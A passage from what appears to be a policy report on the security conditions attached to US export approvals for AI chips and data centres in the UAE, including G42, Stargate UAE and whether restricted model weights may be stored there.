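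Some secrecy is sensible, since a published floor plan or guard schedule would help a thief. But if the basic requirements are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict or prepare to meet them. Officials may also relax a security condition in return for more investment without anyone outside the talks knowing.

Washington has published more about its security conditions in other cases. In January 2026 it set out its conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the Federal Register notice (2026) requires exporters to certify that the buyer has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". "Sufficient" is vague, but the public still knows more about what a Chinese buyer must show than about what G42 must show. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that in 2024 the Biden administration supported Microsoft's deal with G42 while launching the validated end user program for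 data centers, which had public conditions.

Congress and the public have had little chance to comment on the Gulf terms. BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, as US law allows for export controls, but it is taking comments on the November rule until January. The nuclear agreement with the UAE suggests a better approach, in which the two governments would publish the host state's promises and the minimum security controls and keep only the details of each site secret. Assessors would then know what to test, though negotiators would lose some room to bargain.

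### Whether restricted weights may be stored at the sites

The Gulf agreements are mostly about chips, and no published term specifies whether a restricted model's weights may be stored there. The July rule does not address the subject, and neither did the March draft, according to The Indian Express. In November, BIS removed the entry for model weights from the control list, Morrison Foerster reported. The UAE Embassy describes the partnership as a benchmark for securing "AI models, semiconductors and data", but gives no terms for the models.

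In May 2024, Microsoft president Brad Smith told Reuters that a later phase of the company's deal with G42 might involve exporting model weights. He described one possible safeguard as a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted access. Nothing public shows whether Microsoft built such a vault or whether the US government approved such an export.

OpenAI's plans are the best sign that advanced weights will end up in the UAE. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI, partly to run models for customers in the region, so OpenAI will presumably store weights there. It could still keep its most dangerous models in the United States and serve only ordinary ones from Abu Dhabi.

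The operator may well be American. The US Commerce Department said G42 would build the wider campus, American companies would help operate it, and the computing power would be reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. The 2025 rule's distinction between American and Emirati operators would have mattered here, but the rule is no longer in effect.

Counting chips would not reveal whether a model had leaked. Eight GB300-generation GPUs have enough memory for the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example, so G42's 2025 allocation alone could hold more than 4,000 copies.

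A developer planning to put a restricted model in Abu Dhabi should therefore ask the Commerce Department in writing whether it may do so, and ask both governments for promises that explicitly cover the model's weights. The Emirati promise should cover copying as well as seizure, and apply to the security services as well as the police. If the UAE refuses to put that in writing, the developer should offer access from servers in the United States instead.
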